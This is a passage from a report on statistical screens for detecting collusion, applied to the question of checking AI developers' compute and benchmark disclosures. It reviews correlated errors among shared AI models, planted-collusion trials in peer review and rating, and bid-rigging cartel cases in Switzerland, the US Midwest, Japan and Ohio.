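The theorem applies only if each reporter's whole history is unchanged, including the way its errors follow one another over time, and cruder schemes would alter that history. It also does not apply to tests that compare reporters. Those tests need a realistic estimate of how closely honest reporters' disclosures move together, which shared technology may be changing.

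### Shared AI models as a common cause

Two companies that use the same AI model to prepare their reports may make the same errors without any contact. Xu and colleagues measured this effect in simulated auctions. They gave 20 language models from 19 developers three different sets of instructions each, making 60 bidding agents. The agents bid on the same series of orders. The researchers adjusted the bids for features of each order, such as size and urgency, and then correlated what remained.

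The table shows the average correlation at a low setting of "temperature", which controls how much randomness a model adds to its answers.

| What the auditor accounts for | Two agents on the same model | Two agents on different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the six order features | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| All six features | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| All six, plus their squares and combinations | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

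An auditor who knew only two of the features would have found a weak link between agents on different models. That link came from the missing features and disappeared when the auditor included them. The link between agents on the same model remained, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.078.

A correlation of 0.053 is so small that, by Fisher's formula, a test of a single pair would need about 1,370 shared rounds to have an even chance of detecting it. The result is also fragile, because the researchers tried five temperature settings and, with the most thorough auditor, the confidence interval excluded zero only at this one. Most of the models were small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so current ones may behave differently.

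Forecasting experiments have found much stronger correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known outcomes. The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, although different companies had built them. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents that ran on the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68. By the formula for the variance of correlated reports, n reports with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, so ten such agents are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

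Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, since forecasters all try to estimate the same truth, while bidders have no right answer to converge on. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, and this alone produces a correlation. Disclosures of benchmark scores or compute are more like forecasts in this respect, because there is a true figure and some figures are harder to estimate than others.

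Using models from different providers may not make reporters independent. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Counting providers therefore overstates the number of independent opinions.

Estimates of dependence partly reflect the analyst's modelling choices. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Under earlier methods, which accounted for each model's overall ability, the models agreed far more often than independence would predict. When the reanalysis also accounted for differences in question difficulty, most of the excess agreement vanished, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly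 negative.

They also proved that a sufficiently flexible set of background factors makes any data look conditionally independent. Suppose A and B each either report an incident in a given quarter or do not. An analyst could invent four kinds of quarter: both report, only A reports, only B reports, neither reports. Once the kind of quarter is known, whether A and B report is certain, so no correlation remains, and even two developers in perfect collusion would pass a test of conditional independence.

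An analyst can unintentionally end up with factors this crude by estimating them from the suspects' own reports. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations shrank to noise because the method treated every mistake the models shared as a sign of a hard question. The correlations reappeared when they added other companies' models. For all 72 models together, they could not tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method missed their dependence.

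A regulator of a small industry has the same problem, since it may have no reporters outside the suspected group. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the factors based on knowledge of how the data arise, and repeating the analysis with several reasonable sets of factors. A flag that appears with only one set is weak evidence.

### The floor set by honest dependence

Even with well-chosen factors, honest reporters may remain correlated. The test of conditional independence checks whether a correlation differs from zero, and the smallest correlation it can detect shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of shared reports. But if honest pairs are correlated, flagging only 5% of them requires a threshold at the 95th percentile of their correlations. That percentile depends on the industry, not on n, so collecting more data does not lower it.

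Xu and colleagues measured this floor in a live market on the Ethereum blockchain, where specialist firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added next. Their data covered 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days. After accounting for public information, they took the 55 pairs of builders that shared the most auctions and recalculated the correlations using more and more of those auctions.

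| Shared auctions used | Correlation that 95% of pairs would stay below by chance | Correlation that 95% of pairs actually stayed below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

Thirty times as much data removed most of the chance correlation but barely changed the real correlation. Some pairs were not rivals, because one company may lawfully bid under several names. Excluding pairs known to belong to one operator left a floor of 0.81 among all pairs with enough shared auctions. Excluding pairs that submitted their bids at almost the same moment, and so might share equipment, lowered the floor to 0.50. Such a test would miss two colluding builders with a correlation of 0.4, however long the authorities watched them.

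The floor may be too high, because nobody has established that the remaining pairs are honest. If some of them collude, their correlations have raised the floor and made their collusion harder to detect. The floor could instead be too low if the timing filter removed pairs that were genuine competitors. The market is also weak evidence about AI agents, since Xu and colleagues note that the builders do not run language models. The method still applies to disclosures. A regulator should measure how strongly honest reporters' disclosures are correlated and not assume that the correlation is zero.

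In the clearest example in the data, five pairs of names had correlations of up to 0.99 and almost never outbid each other. Any screen for collusion would flag these pairs first, but each pair belonged to a single company. Because lawful shared control and conspiracy produce the same pattern, the researchers suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to tell the two apart.

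Researchers calculated the concentration of one day of bids as the sum of the squares of each participant's share, a standard measure. The inverse of this sum is the number of equally sized participants that would produce the same concentration. That number was about 15 when they counted the 40 bidding names separately, and fell to about 4 when they grouped the names by known operator. For AI disclosures, the same exercise would mean finding out how many separate estimating methods, evaluators and AI tools were used to produce the filings. If five developers all rely on one contractor's estimate, their reports contain only one independent figure.

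## Trials in which researchers planted the collusion

To measure how often a test catches colluders, researchers have to know who colluded. Real colluders seldom admit it, so several teams have planted collusion themselves, either by altering real data or by telling volunteers to cheat. Most of these trials concern peer review at computer science conferences, where many authors also review papers. Organisers have discovered groups who arranged to review one another's work and score it highly.

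### Tests of who benefits

A dishonest report usually helps the person who files it, and a test can look for that benefit. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2021), in *Catch Me if I Can*, ran games in which they told 55 students to misrank other players' items so that their own would finish higher. Each game had 20 players, and each player owned an item with a value from 1 to 20. Players saw the values of four other items and ranked them, and the final order came from adding up the positions in everyone's rankings.

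For each player, the analyst takes the final position of the player's own item and subtracts the average position it would have reached if the player had ranked the four items at random. The analyst adds up these differences, then repeats the calculation many times, each time shuffling which player owns which item. Honest players' rankings do not depend on what they own, so the real total should look like the shuffled ones. If it is more favourable to the players than about 95% of the shuffled totals, the test flags the group. Stelmakh and colleagues proved that the false-positive rate is at most 5% if the organisers assign items at random and honest players' errors are unrelated to the items they own. Conferences usually violate the first condition because they match papers to reviewers by expertise.

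A variant of the test uses an outsider's impartial rankings and calculates each player's gain as if everyone else had been honest. The table shows how often each version flagged the students.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With impartial rankings | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

Nearly every student manipulated in every round, so a perfect test would have scored 100% each time. In the first four rounds, the students believed their rivals were honest computer programs and chose tactics that would work against honest rivals. The test detects only manipulation that succeeds, and these tactics often failed when the version without impartial rankings judged them against the other students' distorted rankings. The impartial rankings gave the other version an undistorted standard of comparison. Stelmakh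 and colleagues attribute the poor result in round 5 to an unlucky draw of who ranked whom. When they simulated 1,000 draws for each round, the version with impartial rankings had some power in all five.

Each student cheated alone, so the test responds to a shared incentive as readily as to an agreement. It also gives one result for all the players together and does not identify individual cheaters.

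*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* applies a similar idea to groups. Its method is based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which charges each bidder for its effect on the others, calculated by working out the result without that bidder. The analyst deletes a suspected group's reviews and recalculates which papers the conference would accept. A promotion test counts how many accepted places the group's own papers lose, and a suppression test adds up how much the average scores of outsiders' papers rise. A variance test keeps the reviews and measures how much reviewers disagree about the group's papers, because mixing inflated scores with honest ones spreads the scores out. Each test compares the group with 200 random groups of the same size and flags it if the p-value is below 1%.

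The researchers planted collusion in two sets of scores. One came from ICLR 2021, a machine-learning conference with 2,594 submissions, and the other from a volunteer experiment with 136 reviewers. They picked reviewers at random, made them 2.5 times as likely to review one another's papers, and rewrote their scores in one of seven patterns. At one extreme, colluders gave their partners top marks and everyone else low marks. At the other, their scores shifted by a tenth of the scale. The researchers ran each combination of pattern and group size 50 times.

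| Test | Group size needed, ICLR | Group size needed, volunteer experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | about 20 | about 10 |
| Promotion | about 50 | about 40 |
| Variance | about 80, and only for blatant patterns | never detected |

Each test flagged honest groups less than 1% of the time, as intended. The promotion test needs large groups because a paper's outcome changes only if its score crosses the acceptance line. The variance test failed in the volunteer experiment because colluders soon made up most of the reviewers of their own papers, leaving few honest scores to compare with theirs. All the tests stop working once colluders approach half of all reviewers, because their scores then determine what looks normal.

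These figures assume that someone has already named a suspected group. Organisers who have no suspects cannot test every possible group, so the researchers also built a search that starts from clusters of reviewers with similar interests and employers. It corrects the p-value for the number of groups it tries. With a planted ring of about 30 among 6,385 reviewers, the widest version of the search returned a statistically significant group every time. For small rings, that group had about 150 members, so at least four out of five people in it were honest. In a stricter version, more than 90% of the people named were colluders when rings were large, but the search found only about a fifth of the colluders and needed rings of about 120 to reach significance consistently.

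### Tests of mutual bidding

Before a conference assigns papers, reviewers usually "bid" on those they would like to review. Colluders can use these bids to obtain one another's papers, so a group whose members all bid on one another's work is suspicious. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* tests whether bids alone can reveal such groups. The researchers used real bids by 596 reviewers at AAMAS 2021, a conference on autonomous agents, and artificial bids by 2,483 reviewers modelled on another conference. They chose between 2 and 34 authors at random and added bids among them until a set share of the possible links between members existed (the group's density). They ran several algorithms that search for unusually dense groups, 50 times at each size and density.

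The algorithms always return a group, so the researchers could not fix a false-positive rate in advance. Instead, they counted the honest groups that were at least as dense. The table gives TellTail's results for groups in which every member bid on every other member's work. TellTail, an algorithm that had earlier found fake followers on Twitter, performed best overall in this version of the trial. Overlap is the number of people in both the true group and the returned group, divided by the number in at least one of them.

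| Group size | Honest groups like this, AAMAS | Average overlap, AAMAS | Honest groups like this, artificial bids | Average overlap, artificial bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 1% | 520 | 0% |
| 8 | 0 | 2% | 54 | 1% |
| 10 | 0 | 2% | 0 | 3% |
| 12 | 0 | 3% | 0 | 33% |
| 14 | 0 | 85% | 0 | 78% |
| 16 | 0 | 96% | 0 | 96% |

Detection failed for groups of six or fewer because some honest groups looked the same. Groups of 10 or 12 had no honest look-alikes in either set, but TellTail still missed most of them because it rated smaller or looser honest groups as more suspicious. With 10 colluders, the best average overlap any algorithm achieved was 31%. Colluders who left out some bids were harder to find. At a density of 80%, TellTail needed groups of about 22 to succeed, and at 60% it failed on the AAMAS data even with 34. Groups that no algorithm found could still get a colluder assigned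 to up to 30% of their papers.

Pairs of colluders are even harder to detect. In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian (2026) simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. Of the reviewers, 5% had agreed to trade favourable reviews, often with strangers they had met online. Xing and Brian set four types of detector to a false-positive rate of 5% and scored them by F1, which combines the share of colluders found with the share of flags that are right. Flagging people at random would score about 0.05. The best detector scored 0.156 against straightforward pairs, and no detector scored above 0.322 against any form of collusion tested. At that false-positive rate, a score of 0.322 means finding about 37% of the colluders, with about 28% of the flags correct.

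The collusion was also hard to see in summary figures. In the most damaging case at that level of collusion, 70 honest papers lost their places, but the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations because the papers that replaced them were almost as good. A regulator that looked only at the industry average of developers' disclosures could miss collusion in the same way.

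### Raters who copied one another

*Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) studies paid online product raters who collude only to avoid work. In a colluding group, one person rates the products, the others copy the ratings with small changes, and all of them collect the fee. The researchers generated 5,100 artificial surveys, each with 60 raters and 20 products, in which between none and half of the raters colluded. They also used real ratings from 123 people, 36 of whom had admitted colluding in about six groups of 2 to 11.

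Their algorithm subtracts each product's average rating, which leaves every rater with a list of deviations. It then compares each pair of raters, with deviations aⱼ and bⱼ on product j, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = Σaⱼbⱼ / [√(Σaⱼ²) · √(Σbⱼ²)]

The similarity is 1 if the two lists are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated. The algorithm flags any pair above 0.85. The researchers chose this threshold by experiment, and it does not guarantee a particular false-positive rate. In artificial surveys where half the raters colluded, the algorithm found 93% of the colluders, and 99% of its flags were correct. On the real ratings it found 95%, and 86% of its flags were correct. Those percentages imply about six wrong flags among some 85 raters who had not confessed, a false-positive rate of about 7%, though some of the six may have colluded and denied it.

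Copying distorted the averages even though nobody intended it to, because one person's opinion counted several times. The average rating moved by at least 5.3% for half of the 20 real products, and by 17.9% for one. When the researchers merged each detected group into a single rater, the median error fell to 0.7% and the largest to 2.9%.

The variance would have changed much less. It equals half the average squared difference between pairs of raters, and two raters who copy each other differ very little. Copying lowers the expected variance by roughly the share of pairs in the same colluding group. The 123 raters form 7,503 pairs, and 36 colluders in groups of at most 11 form at most 168 of them, or about 2%. A test for low dispersion would have had almost no chance of detecting the collusion, while comparing pairs of raters identified nearly every colluder.

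KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warn that their method suits matters of opinion. It would be less reliable for compute totals and benchmark scores, where honest reporters converge on the true figure.

### What planted collusion cannot show

Real people may not collude in the way researchers expect when they plant a colluder. For *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2022), Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues organised a mock conference with 28 invented paper titles. They put most of the 56 students who signed up into groups of two to four. The students first bid according to their own interests, then bid again with instructions to obtain their partners' papers while organisers watched for suspicious bids. Thirty-one completed the second round, using at least five different strategies.

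The researchers mixed each colluding group with honest bidders and ran three simple detectors. One counted how many more negative than positive bids a reviewer had made, and on average it ranked colluders at around the most suspicious quarter of reviewers. The other two, one of which looked for pairs who had bid on each other's papers, did no better than chance. Jecmen and colleagues then simulated conferences of 5,000 reviewers in which scripted colluders imitated the students' strategies, and the search for pairs did extremely well against most of these strategies. Part of the difference is that most scripts made colluders bid on every partner's paper, while some of the students had deliberately held back. Scale also matters, because honest pairs often bid on each other's papers by chance when there are only 28.

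Even the students may be a poor guide to real colluders, because they had no careers at stake. Trials can also understate how well a detector works. Xing and Brian assume that colluders always choose the best available response, so their detectors might do better against careless ones.

The data on honest reviewers are just as uncertain. The AAMAS data leave out reviewers who declined to share their bids, and the researchers assumed that any real colluders would have been among them. Honest reviewers with odd bidding habits may have declined too, which would make the remaining bids more regular than the bids at a real conference.

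The ICLR data raise a more serious problem. The conference keeps its reviewers anonymous, so the researchers assigned the reviews to reviewers at random. This broke up any real collusion, but it also removed honest reasons for reviewers to score alike, such as shared tastes within a research field. The comparison groups were also random. The false-positive rate of under 1% therefore applies to honest people with nothing in common, and specialists who honestly prefer the same kind of paper could be wrongly flagged much more often. Developers who share suppliers and estimating methods are more like those specialists than like a random group.

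### Group size and the number of developers

Group size mattered in every trial that varied it, but the number of reports from each member also mattered. The ICLR reviewers wrote three or four reviews each, and even the most sensitive test needed a group of about 20. In the volunteer experiment, where reviewers wrote seven or eight each, about 10 were enough. The paid raters each scored up to 20 of the same products, and the algorithm found nearly all the colluders, in groups of 2 to 11. The comparison is rough because the trials differ in other ways, but the paid raters' results also improved with more data. In the artificial surveys, accuracy reached 99% once each person had rated about 25 products.

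Small groups can also gain the most from collusion. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a paper's chance of acceptance was 25% without collusion. Trading reviews raised it by 3.2 percentage points for a pair and 4.8 for a group of four, but by less for larger groups.

Tests that compare a suspected group with other groups of the same size have a further problem in an industry with five leading developers. Five developers form only ten pairs, so even the most suspicious pair has a p-value of 1 in 10 and cannot pass a 5% threshold. Eight developers form at most 70 groups of any one size, which is too few for the 1% threshold in the ICLR trial. If three of five developers collude, they are the majority, and the honest developers look unusual.

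An analyst would therefore have to compare pairs of developers over many reports, as the study of paid raters did. If developers publish scores on the same 20 benchmarks, a single round of models could give the analyst 20 figures to compare, though errors on related benchmarks may not be independent. Collecting 20 quarterly compute totals would take five years.

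## Bidding cartels: tests run on firms that had colluded

Unlike planted colluders, who have little to lose, builders who rig public contracts risk fines and prison. Economists have tried the tests on builders with a record of collusion, for whom court cases or a competition authority's findings give some evidence of what they did.

### Road contracts in the American Midwest

Bajari and Ye tried their tests on bids for seal coating, a cheap treatment in which a crew spreads oil and crushed rock over a road to extend its life. Between 1994 and 1998, public bodies in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota awarded 495 of these contracts, worth $92.8 million. In the 1980s, the owner of the market's largest company, company 2 in the paper, had received a one-year prison sentence for rigging bids, and the owners of companies 1 and 5 had paid fines for rigging bids with it. For a time, none of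 the three could bid for public seal-coating work.

The analysis needed an engineer's estimate of each contract's cost, which Bajari and Ye had for only 138 usable contracts. They divided each bid by the estimate, allowed for public facts such as distance and backlog, and tested the 23 pairs of companies that had met on at least four contracts. Four pairs failed the test of conditional independence at a 5% threshold, and one failed the test of exchangeability. If all the companies were honest, about one pair would fail each test by chance.

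Bajari and Ye set aside three of the five pairs because the companies in each had bid against each other at most 15 times in five years and, according to people in the industry, worked in different submarkets. The remaining pairs were companies 2 and 4, whose residuals had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 shared contracts, and companies 2 and 5, which failed the exchangeability test with a p-value of 0.004. The paper's introduction says that authorities had previously sanctioned the owners of companies 2, 4 and 5, but its detailed account of the sanctions lists company 1 and not company 4.

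Both flags are weaker than they look. Because the regression gave each contract its own term, and contracts drew 3.3 bidders on average, equally noisy honest companies would have a correlation of about −0.44 rather than 0. A correlation as far from that figure as −0.52 would arise by chance more than a third of the time, while the −0.15 between companies 2 and 5 would look unusually high. This calculation is rough because the companies were probably not equally noisy. The exchangeability result is not significant after correcting for the 23 pairs tested, which lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.2%.

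Bajari and Ye then compared three explanations of the bids: no collusion, a cartel of companies 2 and 4, and a cartel of companies 2 and 5. Each explanation implies a cost behind every bid. A competitive bidder weighs a higher margin against a greater risk of losing, so an analyst who knows how rivals usually bid can work out which cost would make the observed bid the best choice. Cartel members do not compete with each other, so if the bidder is in a cartel, the same bid implies a lower cost and a larger markup.

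Two experienced contractors, both from the 11 largest companies, judged which markups were plausible. They put the median markup at 5% and thought only 1% of markups exceeded 15%.

| Explanation | Median markup implied by the bids | Markup exceeded by a tenth of the bids | Bids that imply a negative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | 3.3% | 24% | 3% |
| Companies 2 and 4 collude | 4.1% | 34% | 5% |
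| Companies 2 and 5 collude | 4.5% | 58% | 7% |

Bajari and Ye used Bayes's theorem to combine the contractors' beliefs with the bids and found that the probability of competition was close to 1. They preferred this explanation because the alternatives required markups the contractors considered implausible.

This verdict rests heavily on the two contractors, who worked in the suspect market and might have had reasons to understate its profits. The competitive model also implies far more high markups than they thought possible, and was chosen only because the other two candidates did worse. The candidates did not include a cartel that scaled up its bids, which would pass both tests. Bajari and Ye do not treat the result as definitive proof. Nobody has established whether these companies were still colluding in the 1990s, so the data cannot show how often the tests are right.

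### A Swiss cartel that mostly passed

From January 1999 until the spring of 2005, every road builder in the Swiss canton of Ticino belonged to a cartel that rigged every road contract. Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, used this known case of collusion to measure how well Bajari and Ye's tests work.

A written agreement required the road builders in Ticino to meet every week. They assigned each contract to one member, mainly by spare capacity and distance from the site, and set its price. The other members submitted higher "cover bids" to make the bidding look competitive. Outsiders could hardly enter the market because the members controlled the asphalt plants and had agreed not to sell to them. Local politicians eventually began to suspect the prices, and the competition authority found that road-building prices in Ticino had continued to rise in 2002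 while they fell in the rest of Switzerland. Prices elsewhere gave the authority a benchmark from outside the cartel. After the cartel collapsed, bids came in 25–30% below the engineers' estimates.

Every builder had colluded with every other, so a perfect test would have flagged every pair. The table shows how many pairs failed at a 5% threshold.

| | During the cartel (133 pairs) | After the cartel (47 pairs) |
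|---|---|---|
| Failed conditional independence | 11% | 15% |
| Failed exchangeability | 32% | 9% |
| Failed at least one test | 40% | 23% |

The conditional independence test did not reject competition for 89% of the pairs, and it flagged a smaller share during the cartel than afterwards. It therefore gave no useful information. The exchangeability test did better but still missed two pairs in three. The figures for the period after the cartel are less reliable because they come from only about 40 contracts.

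Imhof recommends that authorities look more closely at a market when at least half of the pairs fail one of the tests. Under that rule, the Ticino cartel would not have been flagged at the usual 5% threshold.

Builders 9 and 15 show why the independence test missed the collusion. They bid on the same 62 contracts. On 50 of them, both were covering for a third builder, and their bids moved up together, with a residual correlation of 0.35. On the other 12, one of them won while the other covered for it, and the correlation was −0.89. The two patterns cancelled out, so the correlation across all 62 contracts was only −0.06. When Imhof kept only the contracts that one member of a pair had won, 24 of 35 pairs failed the test.

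Part of that improvement may come from how the contracts were selected. The winner's bid is by definition the lowest, so choosing contracts that one of two builders won pairs a low residual with a higher one. This creates a negative correlation even between honest builders. Imhof did not repeat the exercise on the contracts awarded after the cartel, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the selection.

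The cartel also did well on exchangeability because it allocated contracts by capacity and distance, the same factors the regression uses to explain competitive bids, so the rigged bids still followed the builders' costs. It also helped that Ticino had no outsiders whom a member could treat differently from its partners.

### Measures of bid spread

Much simpler measures revealed the cartel clearly. A companion paper, *Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging* (Imhof, 2017), examined the spread of bids for each contract.

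The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. Dividing by the average makes it possible to compare a small contract with a large one. The relative distance is the gap between the two lowest bids, divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. Skewness measures whether the bids have a longer tail on the low side or the high side:

skewness = n / [(n − 1)(n − 2)] · Σ[(bᵢ − b̄) / s]³

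Here bᵢ is one bid, b̄ the average, s the standard deviation and n the number of bids. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives the largest ones the most weight, so one bid far below the rest makes the result negative.

Suppose that five builders bid 100, 105, 108, 114 and 123 thousand francs for a contract. The average is 110 and the standard deviation 8.9, so the coefficient of variation is 8.1%. The relative distance is the gap between the two lowest bids, 5, divided by the standard deviation of the four losing bids, 7.9, which gives 0.63. Now suppose that the builders rig the contract and bid 125, 130, 132, 133 and 135. The two lowest bids are still 5 apart, but the losing bids are closer together, so the relative distance rises to 2.4. The table compares both examples with the medians in Ticino.

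| | Competitive example | Ticino after the cartel | Rigged example | Ticino during the cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 8.1% | 8.1% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Relative distance | 0.63 | 0.62 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Skewness | 0.7 | 0.4 | −1.1 | −1.3 |

Imhof attributes the pattern to how cartels work. Members tell one another to bid above a certain figure, which removes the low bids. They cannot bid much higher because the buyer's engineers know roughly what the work should cost, so the bids converge. Buyers also consider quality and timing, so the cartel leaves a gap, often of 3–5%, to make the chosen winner clearly the cheapest. The losing bids are close together because no loser wants to look expensive or spend time calculating a bid that is meant to fail.

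Imhof flagged 82% of the contracts from the cartel years using the coefficient of variation and the relative distance together. The independence test and these simple measures disagreed partly because they measure different things. If a cartel halves every residual, the correlations stay the same but the spread of the bids shrinks. The independence test also compares the cartel with a theoretical value of zero, while the simple measures compare it with the same market at another time.

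The simple measures therefore need a period or a similar market in which firms are known to have competed. Ticino had such a period after the cartel collapsed, and another during a price war in 1998, when the median coefficient of variation was 9.2%. In the three years before the price war, the median was 4.0%. Imhof thinks it very likely that the builders were then rigging some contracts, but without the later years an analyst might have taken these values as normal. The measures can also mislead, since in five of the contracts awarded after the cartel ended, the lowest bid was still more than 5% below the next one, which Imhof attributes to the sudden fall in prices.

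A cartel can also evade these measures by raising all its bids by the same percentage. If the five competitive builders each raised their bid by 25%, the average and all the distances would grow by 25%, so the three values in the first column would not change.

### Missing bids in Japan

A gap between the winner and the runner-up can also be evidence in its own right, without a comparison period. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, studied about 7,100 auctions for public works held by Japanese municipalities and 78,000 held by the national construction ministry. For every bid they calculated

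Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price

where the reserve price is the most that the buyer will pay. Δ is negative for a winner and positive for a loser. Many losing bids were close to the winning one. In the municipal auctions, half of them were within 2% of the reserve price. But very few were extremely close, so a chart of all the values of Δ has a hole around zero.

The hole is suspicious because a winner with no close rival could have charged more. Let D(b) be a firm's chance of winning with a bid of b, and c its cost. A competitive firm chooses b so that no higher bid b′ would earn it more on average:

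(b − c)·D(b) ≥ (b′ − c)·D(b′)

Rearranging gives b·D(b) − b′·D(b′) ≥ c·[D(b) − D(b′)]. The right-hand side cannot be negative, because costs are not negative and a higher bid never wins more often. Therefore

b·D(b) ≥ b′·D(b′)

A competing firm that raises all its bids by 1% should expect to lose at least about 1% of its wins. Suppose a firm wins 200 of 1,000 auctions. With bids 1% higher, it should have won 198 or fewer. If it would still have won all 200 against its rivals' actual bids, it repeatedly passed up extra profit. Ruling out chance would take a larger sample, but a cartel member that has agreed its price in advance has a reason to bid this way.

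Chassang and colleagues also checked whether firms would have earned more by bidding less. In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, firms won 22.6% of the auctions they entered and would have won 66.2% with bids 2% lower. A firm with costs of 95 that bid 100 would have earned an average of 5 × 0.226 = 1.13 per auction. By bidding 98, it would have earned 3 × 0.662 = 1.99.

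The two checks work best together. A firm with low costs has good reason not to raise its bid, because it would risk losing a valuable contract, and a firm with high costs has good reason not to cut its bid, because its margin is already thin, but the same firm cannot use both excuses. In Tsuchiura, the check on higher bids alone implied, with 95% confidence, that at most 87% of the bids could have been competitive. Using both checks, and assuming markups of at least 2.5%, lowered that limit to 40%. When all the municipal or all the national auctions were pooled, the check on higher bids found very little, probably because honest bids filled in the hole left by collusive ones.

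The hole is closely associated with known collusion. Japan's competition authority had implicated four groups of builders in the national data. After its investigations began, the hole disappeared for the makers of traffic signs, bridges and floodgates. It remained for the suppliers of pre-stressed concrete, who initially denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

### Tests that honest firms pass

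Bajari and Ye's tests can flag honest firms when the analyst overlooks a cost that the firms know about. Chassang and colleagues designed their test so that any competitive firm passes, whatever it knows about its costs and rivals, except for a small rate of chance errors that the analyst sets. Such tests are sometimes called safe. An equivalent test for compute filings would flag only totals that no honest estimating method could produce.

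The guarantee holds only if firms learn the results of past auctions and have realistic beliefs about their chances, and if winning one contract does not change the cost of the next. The analyst must also choose which auctions to include using only information that the firms had when they bid, which rules out selecting auctions by who won them, as in Imhof's comparison of winners with their cover bidders. The guarantee also means that the test has low power, since a cartel passes if its bids could have come from some competitive market.

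Safe tests also keep a cartel from using the authority's screening to discipline its members. When honest firms can fail a test, a cartel can threaten its members with an investigation, because a member who starts to compete may be flagged for it. With a safe test, a firm that leaves the cartel and bids competitively does not face this risk. Chassang and colleagues cite a proof in a companion paper that screening with safe tests always leaves cartels worse off, even when they know the test and adapt to it.

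Authorities have long treated tied and nearly tied bids as suspicious, so cartels may have created the hole by learning to keep their bids apart. If they now filled it with losing bids just above the winning one, more losers could have won by bidding slightly less, and the cartel might fail the other check.

*Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for markets without a hole in the distribution of bid differences. When two competing firms bid almost the same amount, which of them wins is close to random. Narrow winners and narrow losers should therefore be alike in every other respect, such as their backlog of work or whether they held the previous contract. Cartels often reserve a contract for the incumbent or take turns, and either practice makes the two groups differ. If an incumbent won 70 of 100 near-ties against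 a single challenger, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

Kawai and colleagues tried the test on the Ohio school milk auctions, in which dairies had agreed not to undercut whichever of them had supplied a district the year before. Narrow winners were significantly more likely than narrow losers to be incumbents in auctions where every bidder was implicated. There was no significant difference in auctions where no bidder was implicated, even though that sample was more than ten times as large. This is better evidence than the Midwest or Ticino data, because it tests the method on guilty and apparently honest firms in the same industry.

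Firms that pass a test may have learned to hide their collusion. Nakabayashi (2023) describes a field experiment that gave a random selection of Japanese firms evidence of their own illegal bid-rigging. Those firms' bids then passed the test that had exposed them, but the study found signs that they were still colluding and concealing it. This is consistent with the proof about safe tests, which implies that hiding leaves a cartel worse off, but not that the cartel will stop colluding. Imhof adds that beating a screen takes extra coordination, which may leave more evidence for investigators.

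### What an authority may do with a flag

The OECD found that opening cases is one of the main uses for flags, and Swiss law requires "sufficient suspicion" to open one. Imhof thinks his measures would have met this standard in Ticino, but he does not think they prove a case by themselves. He also thinks a test must be simple enough for lawyers and judges to follow, or they will not approve an investigation or sign a search warrant.

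A flag does not prove that a cartel exists, partly because of false positives. Chassang and colleagues acknowledge that even their test can flag firms that sincerely misjudge their rivals. The test also cannot distinguish a cartel from tacit collusion, in which firms avoid competing without ever making an agreement, because the bids can look the same. Competition law generally punishes only agreements, so a prosecutor needs evidence of contact, such as testimony, messages or records of meetings. In Ticino, that evidence included a written agreement, which the cartel disclosed when it turned itself in to secure immunity.

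Bajari and Ye suggest that an authority should weigh the probability of collusion against the cost of each possible mistake. If p is the probability that a flagged group is guilty, an investigation is worthwhile when

p × (cost of missing a cartel) > (1 − p) × (cost of investigating honest firms)

In the example at the start of this report, one flag in four was correct. At that rate, investigating every flag would be worthwhile if missing a cartel costs more than three times as much as investigating an honest group. Rigged prices in Ticino were perhaps a quarter too high for six years, so missing a cartel in a large market could easily cost that much. A one-in-four chance of guilt would be far too low to justify a fine, since three of every four groups fined would be innocent.

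Kawai and colleagues defend screens on similar grounds. Screens can tell an authority where to look, and courts can consider them when issuing warrants and in civil cases. Kawai and colleagues point to a Swiss investigation that began with statistical screens and ended in a successful prosecution. The possibility of detection also gives cartel members a reason to confess first in exchange for leniency. A procurement office can also act on a flag without accusing anyone, by inviting more bidders or switching to an auction format that is harder to rig.

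## Market quotes: the Libor and Nasdaq cases

The closest precedent for AI developers disclosing their compute is Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, because it relied on companies reporting facts about themselves, whereas a builder's bid is an offer. Large banks reported their own borrowing costs, which outsiders could not easily check, and the reports set the interest on loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars.

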